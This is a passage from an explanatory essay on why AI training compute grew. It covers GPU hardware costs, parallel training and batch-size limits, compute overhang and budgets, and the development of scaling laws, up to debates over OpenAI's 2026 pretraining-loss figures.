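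Andrew Ng, who had worked on the Google experiment, then repeated it at Stanford with a group that included Bryan Catanzaro, by then at Nvidia. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval et al., 2013) describes a system of servers with four GTX 680 gaming cards each, connected by fast network links.

| | Google | Stanford, small system | Stanford, large system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
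| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | about 2 days | about 3 days |
| Accuracy of best neuron on faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

The small Stanford system needed about six machine-days, against Google's 3,000. GPUs were not the only reason for this 500-fold difference. The Stanford team also changed the network's design to suit the chips and trained its layers one after another, whereas Google trained all its layers together.

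The cost of the hardware fell by less than the number of machines. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) repeats Wired's estimates of about $1 million for Google's hardware and $20,000 for Stanford's. The lower figure fits Stanford's three-machine system but cannot be right for the 16-machine system, to which the article attaches it. According to SlashGear's *NVIDIA GPU neural network makes Google's cat-spotter look dumb*, a GTX 680 cost more than $400, so the 12 cards in the smaller system would have cost about $5,000, and the 64 cards in the larger one over $25,000. On that reading, GPUs cut the price by a factor of 50, and each Stanford machine cost nearly seven times as much as each of Google's.

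A university group could afford this kind of research at a price of $20,000. But the 11-billion-weight network did worse than the smaller one at recognising faces, bodies and cats, and Coates and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found a design that made good use of the extra size.

### Did the hardware choose the method?

GPUs alone do not seem to have been enough to set off the growth in training compute. They also sped up support-vector machines (SVMs), the main rival to neural networks in the 2000s. An SVM classifies a new example by comparing it with some of its training examples. Bremer, Johnson and colleagues reported in *Application Kernels on Graphics Processing Units* (2005), two years before CUDA, that a GPU made SVMs 24 times as fast. In 2008, Catanzaro and colleagues used a GPU to train them 9 to 35 times as fast. These speedups match many of those for neural networks, but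 SVMs did not go on to use millions of times more computation.

Part of the reason is that standard SVM training may compare every example with every other, so doubling the data can quadruple the number of comparisons. The largest dataset in the 2008 experiment had 561,012 examples. A full table of comparisons would have had 315 billion entries and taken up more than a trillion bytes, but the card had only 768 million bytes of memory, so Catanzaro and colleagues had to calculate rows of the table as they needed them. The finished SVM also kept about 270,000 of the training examples for later comparisons. In a neural network, by contrast, the computation needed for each pass over the data grows only in proportion to the number of examples, and the finished network stays the same size however many examples it is trained on.

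Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Most of the important ideas existed by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were badly suited to them, and the field had to wait decades for GPUs, which were originally designed for graphics.

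Some early GPU researchers chose or changed their methods to suit the hardware. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues ruled out several methods, including SVMs and decision trees, because they read from memory too often, and picked neural networks as a good fit for the GPU. Coates and colleagues' first program ran at 300 billion operations a second on GPUs capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the network's neurons into blocks, with all the neurons in a block taking input from the same part of the image. This turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplications, and the main steps ran at 700 to 885 billion operations a second.

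But the lottery argument explains less than it appears to. Fit with the hardware alone cannot explain why neural networks beat SVMs, because GPUs sped up both. Companies also adapt hardware and software to a method once it has succeeded, as Nvidia did with its cuDNN library and Google did with its own chip. The argument is also hard to test, because a good idea that failed for lack of a suitable chip leaves few results to compare.

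The hardware explanation fits the timing of research advances fairly well, but it fits the timing of larger budgets badly. Programmable GPUs existed by 2005 but offered little advantage over good CPU code until CUDA arrived. Large gains for neural networks followed within two years, and the first training runs far above the old trend came in 2010, so researchers used the advantage soon after it appeared. However, they did so by buying one or two gaming cards. Companies began very large training runs only in late 2015, years after cheap chips became available.

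### Was cheaper hardware enough?

When companies began to spend heavily, many bought data-centre cards, which gave less speed per dollar. The GTX 580, the card used to train AlexNet, offered 1.58 trillion operations a second for about $500. Nvidia's K80, a data-centre card from late 2014, offered 8.5 trillion for a list price of about $5,000. That was 5.4 times the speed for about ten times the price, so a dollar bought roughly half as much speed as it had four years earlier. Buyers also got much more memory and a design meant for servers that run day and night, and large customers may have paid less than the list price.

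Ready-made machines also carried a premium. *Hardware Guide*, an undated set of instructions for building a neural-network computer, compares Nvidia's four-GPU DevBox at $15,000 with a home-built equivalent at about $6,000.

Gaming cards improved steadily. Nvidia launched the 8800 GTX in 2006 and the GTX 580 in 2010, both at $500 to $600. Peak speed rose by a factor of 4.6 in those four years, or about 1.5 per year. Training compute had grown at almost exactly that rate for decades before 2010, as one would expect if researchers were spending about the same amount on each training run and the growth came from better chips.

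The move from CPUs to GPUs added a further gain, but it could happen only once. If it made training 60 times as fast for the same money, the top of the range that Cireşan and colleagues found, that would add a factor of 1.4 a year when spread over the 12 years from 2010 to 2022. Computation per dollar would then have grown by a factor of about 2.1 a year instead of 1.5, while training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year.

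The jump from GPUs matters much more over a short period. AlexNet used about 800 times as much computation as the old trend implied for 2012. If GPUs account for a factor of 10 to 60, a factor of 13 to 80 remains for everything else, including the use of a second GPU and a training run of nearly a week. On a logarithmic scale, hardware may therefore account for about half of AlexNet's lead over the old trend, though one network is weak evidence.

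Performance per dollar has recently grown by a factor of 1.49 a year, almost the same rate as in the 2000s. At the growth rates Epoch AI estimates, performance per dollar rises 3.3-fold over three years, while the training compute of frontier language models rises 125-fold. The gains in performance per dollar have also been uneven, with almost none until the middle of 2024 and then a rough doubling as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

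## Why could spending not rise all at once?

In 2012 a large company could have paid for a much bigger training run than AlexNet's. Google had just trained one network on roughly $1 million worth of processors, while AlexNet's two GPUs cost about $1,000. But extra GPUs help a training run only if they can share the work, and researchers could not yet split it efficiently across more than a few. Until they learned how, over the next five years or so, a bigger budget mostly paid for more experiments rather than bigger ones.

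### How several chips train one network

The most common method is data parallelism, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the same network. With four GPUs and a batch of 128 images, one training step works like this:

1. Each GPU receives 32 of the images.
2. Each GPU runs the forward and backward passes on its own images. The result is a gradient, the list of slopes for all the weights.
3. The GPUs exchange their gradients and average them.
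4. Each GPU uses the average to update its copy, so all four copies stay identical.

The average of the four averages equals the average over all 128 images, so the step has the same effect as it would on a single GPU. The main alternative is model parallelism, in which each chip holds a different part of the network, as AlexNet's two cards did. The chips then have to exchange the outputs of neurons instead of gradients.

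### The cost of communication

Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds (ms) on one GPU, and exchanging gradients always takes 20 ms. With N GPUs, each does 1/N of the arithmetic, so

speed-up = 100 ÷ (100/N + 20)

| GPUs | Computing | Exchanging | Whole step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ms | none | 100 ms | 1 |
| 4 | 25 ms | 20 ms | 45 ms | 2.2 |
| 16 | 6.3 ms | 20 ms | 26.3 ms | 3.8 |
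| 64 | 1.6 ms | 20 ms | 21.6 ms | 4.6 |

Going from 4 GPUs to 64 costs 16 times as much but makes training only about twice as fast. No number of GPUs could make training five times as fast as on one GPU, because exchanging data between them takes a fifth of the time that one GPU needs for the whole job.

Real systems can do better than this because the backward pass goes through the network one layer at a time, so the GPUs can exchange the slopes for one layer while they compute those for the next. Systems can also do worse, because more machines have to pass more messages, which takes longer, and a GPU with only a few images cannot keep all its processors busy.

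The example also keeps the batch the same size. If each of the 64 GPUs instead gets a full 100 ms of work, the batch is 64 times as large, each step takes 120 ms, and the system processes images 53 times as fast as one GPU. But the larger batch helps only if the network learns about as much from it as from 64 small ones.

Early results were about as discouraging as the table. In *Multi-GPU Training of ConvNets*, Yadan, Adams and colleagues (2013) trained a network of AlexNet's design at Facebook with batches of 256 images. Training took 10.5 days on one GPU, 7 days on two and 7.2 days on four. With four GPUs, each processed only 64 images per step, too few to use the chip fully. Combining data and model parallelism cut the time on four GPUs to 4.8 days, only 2.2 times as fast as one GPU.

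Speech networks were even harder to split across GPUs. Seide, Fu and colleagues calculated in *On Parallelizability of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Speech DNNs* that for a typical network with 46 million weights, data parallelism with batches of 1,024 "does not even scale to 2 GPUs". Model parallelism worked best with just three GPUs. In *1-Bit Stochastic Gradient Descent and Application to Data-Parallel Distributed Training* (2014), the same researchers reduced the traffic between GPUs by rounding each slope to a single bit and carrying the rounding error over to the next batch, with little or no loss of accuracy.

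Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, found a way to split training across GPUs that suited image networks. Their convolutional layers hold few of the weights, so GPUs can exchange the gradients for those layers quickly. He used data parallelism in those layers and model parallelism in the others. Eight GPUs cut training from 98 hours to 15.7, a 6.25-fold speed-up. However, the batch grew from 128 images to 1,024, and the share of images for which the network's top prediction was wrong rose from 42.3% to 43.3%. Using smaller batches in the final layers removed almost half of that increase.

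### How large can a batch be?

The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient for the whole dataset. A larger batch gives a better estimate, so the network can take a longer step. But the error shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. Once the estimate is close to the full gradient, more examples require more arithmetic but barely improve the step.

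Goyal, Dollár and colleagues showed in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) that for ImageNet this point was much further off than most people had assumed. They trained ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, in one hour on 256 GPUs. Five months later, Akiba and Suzuki reported in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) that they had trained it in 15 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, though with somewhat lower accuracy.

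| | GPUs | Images per batch | Time | GPU-hours | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, one server | 8 | 256 | 29 hours | 232 | 23.6% |
| Goyal and colleagues, 32 servers | 256 | 8,192 | 1 hour | 256 | 23.7% |
| Akiba and Suzuki | 1,024 | about 32,000 | 15 minutes | 256 | 25.1% |

Goyal and colleagues relied on two simple changes to the learning rate. They made it 32 times as high when they made the batch 32 times as large, so that one long step replaced 32 short ones. Because this works badly early in training, when the slopes change quickly from step to step, they raised the rate gradually over the first five passes through the data. The error was 41.7% when they left the rate unchanged and 24.8% when they used the higher rate from the start.

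They also did most of the communication during the backward pass, so it added little time. Averaging the 100-million-byte gradient meant moving about twice that amount of data in 120 ms. That required a network speed of about 15 billion bits a second, and their ordinary Ethernet equipment could carry 50 billion. But with batches of about 16,000 images the error rose to 24.8%, and beyond about 65,000 training failed.

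These training runs used almost the same number of GPU-hours as before but finished sooner, so more computation could fit into a given wait. Someone willing to wait 29 hours could now put about 29 times as much computation into one run, if they had a network that could make use of it.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where the benefit of larger batches runs out. They trained networks on a range of tasks with many batch sizes, and counted the steps and examples needed to reach a given level of performance. Their formula can be written in two parts:

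steps = fewest possible steps × (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

examples = fewest possible examples × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. With a batch ten times larger, it takes 1.1 times the minimum number of steps but 11 times the minimum number of examples. That is 45% fewer steps than at the critical size, but 5.5 times as much computation.

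| Task | Critical batch size early in training | Average over training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 1,000 images | 15,000 images |
| Predicting text | 700 tokens (words or parts of words) | 100,000 tokens |
| Playing Atari games | 100 to 1,000 frames | 400 to 8,000 frames |
| Playing the video game Dota 2, one against one | 50,000 frames | 3 million frames |
| Playing Dota 2, five against five | not measured | over 8 million frames (estimate) |

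Harder tasks can therefore use many more chips. At 32 images per GPU, as in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, a batch of the critical size for ImageNet would use about 470 GPUs. These figures are accurate only to within a factor of about ten. McCandlish and colleagues cite other work that used batches of 64,000 images on ImageNet without losing efficiency, and attribute the difference partly to newer training techniques that they had not used themselves.

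More recent work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula in which the critical batch size, the largest that is still efficient, grows with the amount of training text to the power of 0.47. With 100 times as much text, it is about 9 times as large, so training needs more than 11 times as many steps. Each step depends on the one before, so extra copies of the model cannot take different steps at the same time. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), Merrill and colleagues found in 2025 that the critical batch size also changes during a run, starting small, growing rapidly and then levelling off.

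### From eight GPUs to hundreds

OpenAI divided the history up to 2017 into four periods, and limits on parallelism account for most of the differences between them.

| Period | Hardware for large runs | Training compute | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | GPUs uncommon | | |
| 2012 to 2014 | 1 to 8 GPUs | about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP | VGG, an image network: 4 GPUs for 15 days |
| 2014 to 2016 | 10 to 100 GPUs | about 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP | Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser: 16 GPUs for 5 days |
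| 2016 to 2017 | hundreds of GPUs, or specialised chips | often more | Neural Architecture Search: 800 GPUs for 28 days |

From 2012 to 2014, few researchers had the software and equipment to train on many GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, researchers had both, but OpenAI wrote that "diminishing returns on data parallelism" limited the value of larger runs. It attributed the growth after 2016 to very large batches, architecture search, self-play, faster links between chips and specialised hardware such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU).

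The growth in very large runs began in late 2015, well before Goyal and colleagues published their results, so large batches cannot have started it. Some of the biggest early projects avoided the problem by choosing work that splits into independent jobs, such as architecture search. Self-play also splits this way, because a program generates training data by playing against itself, and thousands of machines can play different games at the same time. OpenAI called AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero the most visible public examples of this kind of parallelism.

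Cause and effect may also have run partly the other way, with researchers solving the problem once they wanted larger runs badly enough. Krizhevsky was already raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size in 2014, and a gradual start needs no new hardware. McCandlish and colleagues noted that large batches often need careful tuning, so the fact that they work "can remain undiscovered for a long time". For years, researchers had used much smaller batches than necessary for both ImageNet and Atari games. If demand for larger runs did lead to the solution, a company could probably have sped up the work by hiring more engineers, though buying more GPUs would not have been enough.

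### Was there a compute overhang?

Growth in the training compute of frontier models slowed in about 2018. Epoch AI has suggested that there had been a compute overhang before then, meaning that much more computation was available and affordable than researchers used. Once researchers saw that larger networks gave better results, they could catch up quickly with small but fast-growing groups of GPUs. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, a training run needed better hardware and a large, purpose-built cluster, so growth slowed. Epoch AI stressed that it was not confident in this explanation.

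Spending certainly had enough room to catch up for compute to grow faster for years. Epoch AI found that the compute of frontier models grew by a factor of 6.9 a year from 2010 to mid-2020, against 4.2 a year after 2018. Over eight years, that difference amounts to a factor of about 50, well below the factor of about 1,000 by which Google's processors cost more than AlexNet's cards.

The threshold is plausible too. At a third of its peak speed, Nvidia's K80 would need about 41,000 days to perform 10²² operations, so a three-month run would take about 460 cards, which would cost $2.3 million at list price. Google already had more GPUs than that in 2016, since its architecture search used 800, but connecting them closely enough to train one large network is harder. Sevilla and colleagues note that the largest models must be split into groups of layers spread over many chips, and that designing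 systems to do this efficiently often takes a dedicated engineering team.

Chip counts don't clearly show whether growth slowed after 2016, because the result depends on which system is counted for that year. *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* (Rahman, 2024) compares the 800 GPUs of that architecture search with the 16,384 that Meta used in 2024 for its language model Llama 3.1. On those figures, growth would look like it slowed sharply, from about 4.5 times a year between AlexNet's two GPUs and the 800 to about 1.5 times a year afterwards. But the 800 GPUs were not training one network. If Xception's 60 GPUs are used instead, the number of chips grew 2.3 times a year before and 2.0 times a year afterwards, which is hardly a slowdown.

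### Shortages, budgets and secrecy

Sevilla and colleagues listed several other possible causes, including the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. In 2021, GPUs sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price, and Nvidia had trouble supplying its best data-centre chips. But growth had probably slowed by August 2019, before the shortage began. The shortage is therefore very unlikely to have started the slowdown, though it may have prolonged it.

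Budget caps are harder to dismiss, although spending on frontier runs kept growing until 2023, which rules out a fixed cap. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough outside estimates of $35 million in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million in 2019 for AlphaStar (a program that played the video game StarCraft II), and $4.6 million in 2020 for GPT-3. If accurate, these estimates suggest that companies had reached the most they would pay, but the AlphaGo Zero figure is as doubtful as the early estimates of that program's training compute.

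Budgets could still have slowed growth without stopping it. A laboratory can make a $1,000 experiment ten times as large without asking many people, but it would need wider approval to do the same with a $5 million experiment. This is compatible with the overhang explanation, because an overhang ends when researchers run into some limit, and that limit could just as easily be money as the difficulty of building clusters. The evidence from around 2018 does not show which limit researchers reached first.

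Unpublished models could make growth look slower than it was. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that companies might already be using unpublished systems on the scale of AlphaGo Zero in their products. But this would create a false slowdown only if the compute used for unpublished models grew faster than that used for published ones. There is little sign that this happened up to 2023. OpenAI and Google did not disclose the training compute for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but Epoch AI's estimates for both roughly match what its growth rate since 2018 would predict.

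In 2026, money does not seem to be the tightest limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A case study in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. Physical capacity is growing more slowly than training compute. The training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the power capacity of the largest data centre doubles every ten months.

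Companies can close part of that gap by training for longer, as they have been doing since 2020. But Epoch AI calculated that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that training runs for frontier models will reach that length around 2027. After that, companies would have to add chips faster or devote a larger share of them to a single run to maintain the current rate of growth.

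## Why did researchers expect more computation to give better results?

Before 2017, researchers expected larger training runs to give better results mainly because a few already had. They had good measurements of how accuracy improves with more data, but hardly any of how it improves with more computation. The formulas now called scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size, data or training compute, appeared between 2017 and 2022. By then, training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year for most of a decade.

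### Learning from more data

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) describe trying to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft in limited time. Before designing a new method, they tried existing ones with much more data. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Examples did not need to be labeled by hand, because any well-edited text already contains the right answer. They collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task, and trained four simple methods on larger and larger portions of it.

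Accuracy rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in data, and it was still rising at a billion words. As the data grew from a million words to a billion, one method's error rate fell from 3.8% to 1.2% on "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% on "among" and "between". Banko and Brill suggested that their field reconsider how much time and money it spent on algorithms rather than on data.

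They also found that the data needed correct labels. They gave the program a million words of correct examples, then had it label new text by itself. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell. After 500 million words of this text, it chose between "then" and "than" less accurately than it had at the start.

Eight years later, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google made the case more broadly in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They wrote that in speech recognition and machine translation, "simple models and a lot of data" always beat more elaborate models with less data. Announcing the article on Google's research blog, Pereira (2009) urged researchers to stop trying to write "extremely elegant theories".

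This argument supported using more data, but only weakly supported using more computation. The models that Halevy and his co-authors had in mind were huge tables of how often short sequences of words occur. These tables are built by counting, which takes only a few operations per word however large the table gets. A neural network uses most of its weights on every example, so a larger network needs more computation per example.

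### Why more data needs more computation

A network that uses each weight once per example needs two operations per weight to run and about three times that to train:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of examples processed

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses this approximation for a family of language models. (The factor is larger for convolutional networks, which reuse their weights.) Ten times as many examples therefore require ten times as much computation. If the network is also ten times as large, the total rises a hundredfold.

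Researchers usually want to increase both the size of a network and the number of training examples. A large network with few examples can memorise them instead of learning anything that applies to new ones, a problem called overfitting. AlexNet was at serious risk of overfitting because it had 60 million parameters to set and only 1.2 million labels. Each label picked one of 1,000 categories, which conveys about ten bits of information, so the labels supplied about 12 million bits in total.

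More computation can partly make up for a shortage of data. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, without which they would have had to use a much smaller network. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off half the neurons in certain layers on each example so that neurons cannot rely too heavily on one another. Dropout reduced overfitting but roughly doubled the number of training steps.

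A small network cannot make full use of a large dataset. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on either about a million images from ImageNet or a set of 300 million. They then tested how well each network could learn to find objects in photographs. The extra images raised a 50-layer network's score by 1.87 points and a 152-layer network's by 3 points.

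### What did AlexNet's experiments show?

When the Toronto team wrote in 2012 that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would improve their results, they said that all their experiments pointed that way. The paper reports only a few experiments that bear on the claim:

- **Width.** The full network's top-5 error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers.
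- **Depth.** Removing any of the middle layers made the network's first guess wrong about 2 percentage points more often.
- **Data.** A network with one extra layer, first trained on 15 million images, had an error rate of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for the standard network.

In each of these experiments, more computation went with better results, but together they don't show how much improvement to expect from a given increase. The width experiment compares only two sizes, and the data experiment changes the network as well as the data. Averaging the predictions of five ordinary networks gave an error rate of 16.4%, slightly lower than that of the network trained on 12 times as many images.

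Krizhevsky and colleagues also wrote that their results had improved as they made the network larger and trained it longer, and that they still had "many orders of magnitude to go" to match the human visual system. This gave researchers reason to expect further improvement, but the team did not estimate how much the next tenfold increase in computation would improve results.

Some researchers were more confident than the evidence justified. In a talk at the 2014 NIPS conference, Ilya Sutskever concluded that training a very big network on a big dataset guaranteed success.

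### Was it the data?

Large labelled datasets could instead explain the timing. Until shortly before 2012, most labelled image datasets contained only tens of thousands of images. If researchers had lacked only a dataset like ImageNet, computation might have grown only because datasets did.

Different methods competed on the same images in the ImageNet contest, so the results partly separate the effect of the method from that of the dataset. On the 2010 data, the winning entry had a top-5 error rate of 28.2%, the best later result published before AlexNet was 25.7%, and AlexNet's was 17.0%. The dataset alone therefore did not produce the improvement, though AlexNet needed a dataset of that size.

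The growth in computation also began too early for ImageNet to have started it. Faster hardware allowed Cireşan and colleagues to set their 2010 record for reading handwritten digits with a collection of 60,000 training images that dated from the 1990s.

After 2012, computation seems to have grown faster than data. Sun and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that GPUs had become more powerful and networks larger for five years, while the largest dataset for training image networks had stayed the same size. Researchers still trained much deeper networks on the same million or so ImageNet pictures.

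This was true of public datasets, but Google had a much larger private one. Google had labelled the images automatically, using signals from web pages and users, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. François Chollet used a version of this dataset to train Xception, the network that used 880 times as much training compute as AlexNet. He reported in his 2016 paper that training took about three days on ImageNet and more than a month on Google's images, with 60 GPUs in both cases. The larger dataset therefore accounts for a factor of about ten, or a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

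In other fields, the supply of labels stopped being a limit. AlphaGo Zero produced its training data by playing against itself, so more computation could give it more data. A language model that learns to predict the next word needs no labels, because the text contains the answers, as it did for Banko and Brill. Labelled data therefore helps to explain why image recognition began to improve rapidly when it did, but not why training compute grew for so long and in so many fields.

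### From curves to formulas

In 2017 researchers began to measure these relationships over much wider ranges. Sun and colleagues trained the same network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points.

Starting from the network trained on 300 million images reduced the top-5 error rate on ImageNet modestly, from 6.1% to 5.3%. The researchers had too little computation to make the ten passes through the images they had planned. They stopped after four, which took two months on 50 GPUs. The object-detection score was 35.0 after 1.3 passes, 36.1 after 2.6 and 36.8 after 4, so it was still improving when they stopped. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey of such experiments, cites a 2018 study of Instagram photographs that found the same logarithmic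 pattern. In every paper the survey covered, the size of the network appeared to limit the results.

In December 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, which covered translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, error followed a power law as the amount of data grew. Zhao and Ren redraw the typical curve in three parts. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. Error then falls steadily, and finally it levels off at a floor, because some uncertainty remains however much data there is. In the middle part,

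loss = floor + A × X^(−α)

where X is the amount of data, the size of the model or the training compute, A is a constant, and the exponent α says how quickly the loss falls. The part of the loss above the floor is the excess loss. If X grows tenfold, the excess loss shrinks to 10^(−α) of what it was. Halving the excess loss requires 2^(1/α) times as much of X.

Hestness and colleagues found exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35, so ten times as much data cut error by between 15% and 55%, depending on the task. Better network designs reduced error at every dataset size but did not increase the exponent.

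Their results were about data. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which related loss directly to training compute. They found an exponent of about 0.05 when researchers divide the compute well between a larger model and more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, used more than 400 training runs to fit separate exponents for model size (0.34) and data (0.28). Together these imply an exponent for compute of

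0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15

| Exponent | Excess loss left after 10 times the compute | After 1,000 times | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | 71% | about 1 million times as much |
| 0.15 | 71% | 35% | about 100 times as much |

Although Hoffmann's formula has a higher exponent than Kaplan's, it can predict a smaller improvement from the same increase in compute. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the whole loss by 11%. Hoffmann's has a floor of 1.69, and more compute reduces only the loss above it. DeepMind's model Chinchilla had a predicted loss of 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor. Ten times the compute would remove about 30% of that 0.25, or about 4% of the total loss.

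The two papers also differed on how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. By their formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's data could not get its loss below 1.94, about the same as Chinchilla's.

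By this time, researchers could forecast the results of an expensive training run. GPT-3, which OpenAI released a few months after Kaplan's paper, extended the measured trend to about 100 times more compute, with only small deviations. OpenAI later reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

### Objections over cost

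A power law with a small exponent can also be a reason not to spend more. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues examined more than 1,000 papers and concluded that progress along current lines was quickly becoming economically and environmentally unsustainable. They argued that, in theory, the computation needed should rise with at least the fourth power of the improvement in performance. In a 2021 article, they estimated that for ImageNet it actually rose with the ninth power, so halving the error rate takes about 500 (2⁹) times as much computation.

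Researchers calculated that reducing the network's error rate for first guesses on ImageNet pictures from 11.5%, the rate at the time, to 5% would take about 10²⁸ FLOP and cost $100 billion. That much computation is 20 times the estimated amount used to train Grok 4, the largest publicly known training run.

The paper's estimate of how much computation progress requires has held up better than its conclusion about whether anyone would pay for it. By 2022 the best published error rate on ImageNet was still about 9%. But spending on frontier training runs has kept growing by a factor of two to three or more a year, mostly for language models. The paper's price estimate was also too high. If GPT-4's final run cost $40 million for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then 10²⁸ FLOP would have cost $20 billion at the same rate, though this counts only hardware and electricity.

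Better methods also reduced the computation needed for a given result, as Thompson and colleagues said they would have to. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that a network could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute than in 2012. Such gains could lower spending by making a given result cheaper, or raise it because a larger budget buys a better model than the old curve would predict.

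Gary Marcus, a psychologist, objected in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that neural networks need far too much data and handle unfamiliar situations badly, so other techniques would have to supplement them. Researchers could not answer this objection with scaling laws, because the laws predict average error on text or images like those in the training data. They also don't predict which new abilities will come with a lower error.

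### Pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI has since published some evidence on how loss relates to ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies use log-perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Log-perplexity is the loss from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then averaging the results.

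OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct token a 37%, 40% and 47% chance, respectively. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. This expectation is much more specific than any stated in 2012, but it is also an extrapolation, because no formula gives the abilities that appear at each loss.

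*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the scores for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Across 13 models, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Steady growth in training compute would not produce this pattern under a single scaling law. The excess loss would shrink by the same percentage each year, so the yearly falls would get smaller. Raschka wished that OpenAI had plotted the scores against training compute instead of dates. Without that, one can only calculate how much extra compute it would take to lower the loss from, say, 0.90 by 0.156 in a year:

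- with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, about 45 times as much;
- with an exponent of 0.15 and no floor, about 3.6 times as much;
- with an exponent of 0.15 and a floor of 0.5, about 27 times as much.

Training compute at the frontier grows only about fivefold a year, so better methods or better data probably account for much of the acceleration, unless the floor is very low and the exponent is high.

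The measurements are open to question. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after the pretraining stage. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) found that among models with public weights and the same log-perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, still rose about half as fast as at the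 open-weight frontier. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the index has no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's scores. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

### How much of the growth to 2016 rested on measurement?

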